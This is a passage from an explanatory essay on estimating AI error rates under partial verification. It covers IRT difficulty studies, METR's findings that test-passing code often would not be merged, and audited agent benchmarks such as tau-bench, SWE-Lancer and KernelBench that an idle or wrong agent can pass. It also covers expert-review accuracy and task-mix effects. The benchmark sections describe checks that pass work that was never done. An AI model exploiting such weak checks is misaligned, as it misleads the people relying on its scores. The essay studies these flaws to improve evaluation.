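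Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, used competition maths problems rated 1 to 5 for difficulty. They supplied solutions for levels 1 to 3 but only the questions for levels 4 and 5. They compared generators, which write solutions, with evaluators, which score them. According to *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), the generators trained on easy problems did not necessarily do well on hard ones, but the evaluators could.

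This is encouraging for the use of automated judges, since they are a kind of evaluator. But an evaluator is useful in training as long as it tends to score better answers higher than worse ones, and it can do that while still passing most of the wrong answers on hard problems.

Kordi and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had found good transfer partly because they divided questions into only two or three levels, often using people's opinions of what is hard. They instead calculated difficulty from the answers of thousands of language models on a public leaderboard:

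| Dataset | Content | Questions | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School science | 1,170 | 5,611 |
| GSM8K | School maths problems | 1,319 | 5,870 |
| MATH | Competition maths | 1,324 | 4,437 |
| MMLU-Pro | Expert-level questions in many subjects | 12,032 | 4,359 |
| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 5,250 | 4,354 |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 756 | 4,433 |

The calculation uses item response theory, which educational testers developed for exams. Each model has an ability θ and each question a difficulty β, and the computer looks for the values that best explain who answered what correctly:

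chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Kordi and colleagues sorted each dataset by β and split it into ten equal groups. They trained seven Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one group at a time and tested them on the other nine.

Training helped most on groups of questions of similar difficulty, and helped less as the gap in difficulty grew. On MMLU-Pro, a model trained on the easiest tenth of questions did well on neighbouring groups but much worse on the harder half. When the gap was large enough, training sometimes left the model worse than it was before training, whether the training questions were easier or harder than the test questions. On BBH, for example, training on the hardest questions lowered accuracy on easy ones.

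The result doesn't fully overturn the earlier ones. Kordi and colleagues took all their MATH problems from level 5, so even their easiest group contains only problems that Sun and colleagues counted as hard. Some groups are also very small, such as those for MuSR, which have about 76 questions each. Kordi and colleagues excluded two other datasets from the main results because the models learned too little from groups of fewer than 55 questions. The MMLU-Pro result is stronger evidence because it has about 1,200 questions per group.

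### Good transfer and different error rates

Even perfect transfer in training would not make the error rate on easy outputs a good estimate of the error rate on hard ones. A transfer experiment compares two training sets on the same hard test. Suppose a model gets 60 percent of hard questions right whether it trained on easy or hard ones. Transfer is then perfect, but the model might get 95 percent of easy questions right. Its error rate would be 5 percent on easy questions and 40 percent on hard ones, as in the earlier example.

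In the formula from item response theory, each extra unit of difficulty multiplies the odds of an error by e, or about 2.7. If the error rate on easy questions is 5 percent, it is 12.5 percent on questions one unit harder and 51 percent on questions three units harder. An analyst could in principle use this to predict the error rate on hard questions from the rate on easy ones, but the difficulty values come from models' scored answers to those same questions, so somebody must already have known the answers.

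People's sense of difficulty is a poor substitute for the difficulty scores used by Kordi and colleagues. They compared these scores with school grade, question length, expert ratings and similar measures, and most correlations were close to zero. The number of reasoning steps in a solution correlated with difficulty at 0.49 on GSM8K but −0.08 on MATH. Several large models got a third-grade question wrong about what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving.

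Some of the measures of difficulty predict AI errors, so skipping the hard-looking outputs can bias the sample. On MATH, longer answers went with harder questions (a correlation of 0.56), so reviewers who checked only the short ones would have underestimated the error rate. If what people find hard had nothing to do with what AI gets wrong, reviewers who skipped the hard-looking outputs would still have a fair sample, and weighting by their difficulty labels would achieve nothing.

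All these questions also have an answer key, so a hard answer is as quick to check as an easy one. The studies measure how hard a question is to answer, but reviewers choose which outputs to verify by how hard they are to check.

### Code that passes its tests

Software allows a more direct comparison, because many programs come with automated tests that run quickly. A fuller check is to ask a project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, whether they would merge the code.

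METR's *Research Update* (2025) made a small comparison of this kind. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave 18 real tasks from two open-source projects to an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the tests 38 percent of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand and judged that none was ready to merge:

| Problem | Submissions that failed the tests (11) | Submissions that passed (4) |
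|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar faults | 73% | 75% |
| Other code quality problems | 64% | 50% |

Apart from the first row, code that passed had roughly as many problems as code that failed, so the test results revealed little except whether the code worked. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a submission that had passed, compared with the 1.3 hours maintainers had taken on the original tasks. None of the four submissions that passed was ready, but with so small a sample, the true rate of ready submissions could be as high as 60 percent at 95 percent confidence.

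A larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), used real maintainers. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source projects, counts a solution as correct if it passes the project's tests. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 solutions by five AI models, without being told whether a person or an AI had written them. After an adjustment for inconsistency among maintainers, the share they would merge was on average 24 percentage points below the share that passed the tests.

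The gap also affects estimates of how long a task the models can handle. METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes when its work was graded by the tests and about 8 minutes when it was graded by the maintainers. METR warns that both figures extrapolate from a narrow range of task lengths. The gap may also be different today, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the newest model in the study and much stronger ones have appeared since.

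### The missing half of the comparison

The METR study is itself an example of partial verification. The maintainers mostly reviewed solutions that had passed the tests, whereas doctors mostly verify patients whose test suggests a problem. For almost every solution that failed the tests, METR skipped the review and counted it as unmergeable.

The published figures allow a rough reconstruction. Of about 465 solutions, 265 passed the tests, and the maintainers would have merged about 102 of those. About 200 failed. Maintainers saw 31 solutions that had failed, covering 27 problems, and found that the tests had wrongly rejected valid work on one of the 27. The results depend on how many of the 200 were really good enough to merge:

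| Failed solutions that were mergeable | Share of bad solutions the tests reject | Share of good solutions the tests pass |
|---|---|---|
| None (METR's assumption) | 55% | 100% |
| 3.7% (1 in 27) | 54% | 93% |
| 19% (upper 95% limit for 1 in 27) | 50% | 73% |

The tests reject only about half of the bad solutions under any of these assumptions, so METR's main conclusion holds. How often they reject good solutions is much less certain. METR did not pick the 31 solutions at random, so the true rate could lie outside the table's range. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* gives a reason to expect some wrong rejections, which is that developers write tests to confirm one particular change, and these can reject a different but valid solution. METR replies that people had already screened SWE-bench Verified for such tests, though imperfectly. Having maintainers review 60 randomly chosen failed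 solutions would largely settle the question and add less than a quarter to the work they had already done.

The maintainers' verdicts are not a perfect reference standard either. METR also gave them 47 solutions by human programmers that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers would have merged only 68 percent of them. METR therefore divides the AI models' merge rates by 0.68, which raises the merge rate among solutions that passed the tests from about 39 to 57 percent. This assumes that the maintainers never accept a bad solution. If they accepted one bad solution in ten, the adjusted rate would be 49 percent. The 68 percent also rests on only 47 cases, so chance alone could put the adjusted rate anywhere from about 48 to 72 percent. METR's confidence intervals don't include this uncertainty.

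The maintainers knew the code had passed automated tests. If that affected them at all, it probably made them more lenient, which would mean the real gap is larger.

Both METR studies cover only problems for which somebody had written tests, and METR notes that such problems may be more clearly defined than ordinary programming work. Researchers can compare an easy check with a full one only where an easy check exists. Neither study therefore gives an error rate for work without tests, and no adjustment to the results can supply one.

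### Benchmarks that an idle agent can pass

Easy checks can also pass outputs that anyone would recognise as worthless. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, audited ten popular benchmarks for AI agents. In the airline part of one, τ-bench, an agent acts as a customer service worker. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed under the rules, and the agent is supposed to recognise this and refuse. The scoring counted an empty response as a success on these tasks, so an agent that did nothing passed 38 percent of all the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35 percent.

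For those tasks, the check cannot distinguish an agent that understands the ticket rules from one that doesn't respond. The GPT-4o agent must have failed some tasks that an unresponsive agent would have passed, presumably by taking an action it should have refused. Its 35 percent score doesn't show how many of its successes required any knowledge of the rules.

Zhu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of flaw. A benchmark lacks *outcome validity* if an agent can pass without completing the task, or fail despite completing it. It lacks *task validity* if an agent can complete the task without the ability the benchmark is meant to measure, or if an agent with that ability can't complete it. Of the ten benchmarks, seven had flaws in outcome validity and seven had flaws in task validity. On SWE-Lancer, an agent could score 100 percent without completing any task.

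KernelBench, a benchmark of AI-written code for graphics chips, overestimated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points. It runs each program on random inputs and compares the outputs with a correct program's. This works only if the inputs are varied enough. For instance, the function ReLU turns every negative number into zero, so a program that always returns zero would pass every test on negative inputs. Running more tests of the same type would make the result look more reliable without catching such errors.

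Zhu and colleagues chose well-known benchmarks and looked for faults in them, so these figures don't give a typical error rate for benchmarks. The overestimates they found range from 5 percentage points to a complete failure. But the audit does show that an output that is easy to score can still be scored wrongly.

The measured error of a benchmark also depends on which fuller check it is compared with. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents passed the tests without a correct solution on 5.2 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers in METR's study would have rejected over 40 percent of the passing solutions, even after the adjustment. Part of the difference arises because the first figure counts tasks and the second counts solutions, but most of it probably comes from different definitions of a wrong solution. Maintainers also reject working code that is badly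 written or doesn't follow the project's standards. Which figure is more useful may depend on whether someone needs the program to run once or has to maintain it for years.

### When experts are wrong

The medical corrections treat the reference standard as correct. *DeepFact* (2026) tests how far expert review can be treated the same way for research reports written by AI. One sentence in such a report can combine evidence from several papers, so a reviewer can't check it simply by looking up a quotation.

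In *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, Amazon describes its own project, for which researchers recruited specialists with PhD-level knowledge in fields such as public health and environmental engineering. Each specialist checked claims from reports in their own field. The researchers hid some claims whose answers they already knew among the rest. Working without help, the specialists judged only 60.8 percent of these hidden claims correctly. If a claim is either supported or not, guessing would be right about 50 percent of the time.

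To see what this would do to an accuracy study, take the earlier example in which 15.5 percent of outputs are wrong, and suppose that reviewers check a large random sample. Suppose also that they are equally accurate on right and wrong outputs. Even a judge that never makes a mistake would then look poor:

| Reviewers' accuracy | Error rate they would report | Apparent sensitivity of a perfect judge | Apparent specificity |
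|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 90.9% | 21.8% | 65% | 98% |
| 60.8% | 42.5% | 22% | 89% |

Random sampling doesn't help here, because it only removes bias in which outputs are reviewed, and the reviewers still make mistakes. An analyst who knew exactly how accurate the reviewers were could correct the reported rate. But with reviewers who are 60.8 percent accurate, the corrected estimate would need about 20 times as many reviews to be as precise as with reviewers who are 90.9 percent accurate.

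The project's remedy is called audit-then-score. An AI fact-checker goes through the claims, and when its verdict differs from the recorded answer, it has to submit evidence and a written argument. An expert then compares these with the reasoning behind the original answer and decides which is stronger. After three rounds, the recorded answers were right for 90.9 percent of the hidden claims. Amazon suggests that the same experts did better because comparing two arguments is easier than finding all the evidence from scratch.

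The improvement also took only about half as much effort as the first round. Building the benchmark took more than 400 hours of expert time, and *DeepFact* reports that 65.5 percent of the effort went into the first round and 34.5 percent into the three audits. If the experts had used the audit time to label more claims once each, they would have reduced the random error by about a fifth but corrected none of the wrong answers.

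But experts re-examine a claim only if the AI disputes it. If the first expert and the AI make the same mistake, the wrong answer stays and counts as a success for the AI. This is a form of differential verification, as in the elbow study, where some patients had an X-ray and others a telephone call. It probably inflates the score of the project's own fact-checker, which reached 83.4 percent on the benchmark, compared with 69.1 percent for an earlier system. Sending the auditors a random sample of undisputed claims along with the disputed ones would show by how much.

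The hidden claims provide an independent check, but they may not be typical, because claims whose answers researchers are sure of are probably easier to settle. If so, the experts' accuracy on the remaining claims could be lower than either figure. This matters more as experts do less of the work, and the project plans to have AI agents carry out most future audits, with experts periodically checking the agents against the hidden claims.

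The 60 percent result comes from one unaided pass over an unusually demanding kind of claim, and experts may do far better on a short program or a translation. Expert review can still be useful, but an accuracy study needs to measure how accurate its reviewers are, for example by mixing in outputs with known answers, as this project did.

### The mix of tasks

Success rates can differ as much between types of work as between easy and hard questions of one type. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that from August to mid-October this rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

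Because these rates are so far apart, the overall success rate depends heavily on the mix of tasks. If four-fifths of the tasks were monitoring, the combined success rate for these two types would be 68 percent. If only a fifth were, it would be 36 percent. Reviewers who verified mostly one type of task could therefore misjudge the overall rate by 30 percentage points, even if every verdict was correct. A company can easily correct this error by weighting the results by task type, since it knows which type it assigned.

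A change in the mix of tasks can also look like progress. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October, but OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they hand over to agents. In the example with two types of task, raising the share of monitoring from 10 to 40 percent would lift the combined rate from 30 to 47 percent even if the agents didn't improve. The agents certainly improved in those months, but it is hard to separate that improvement from the effect of any change in the mix.

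Some of the gap between 79 and 25 percent could exist because failures of monitoring are harder to notice than failures of new code. New code either runs or crashes, so many failures are obvious within minutes. If an agent misses a problem in a training run, there may be no sign of it until much later, if ever. The two figures therefore shouldn't be treated as rates for easily verified and hard work.

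Outcomes that nobody could judge are a further difficulty. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, points out that the success charts in an earlier OpenAI report, from September, leave out uncertain outcomes. If a fifth of all tasks were uncertain and agents succeeded in 79 percent of the rest, the success rate for all tasks could be anywhere from 63 to 83 percent. Publishing the number of uncertain outcomes for each type of task would let readers calculate the actual bounds.
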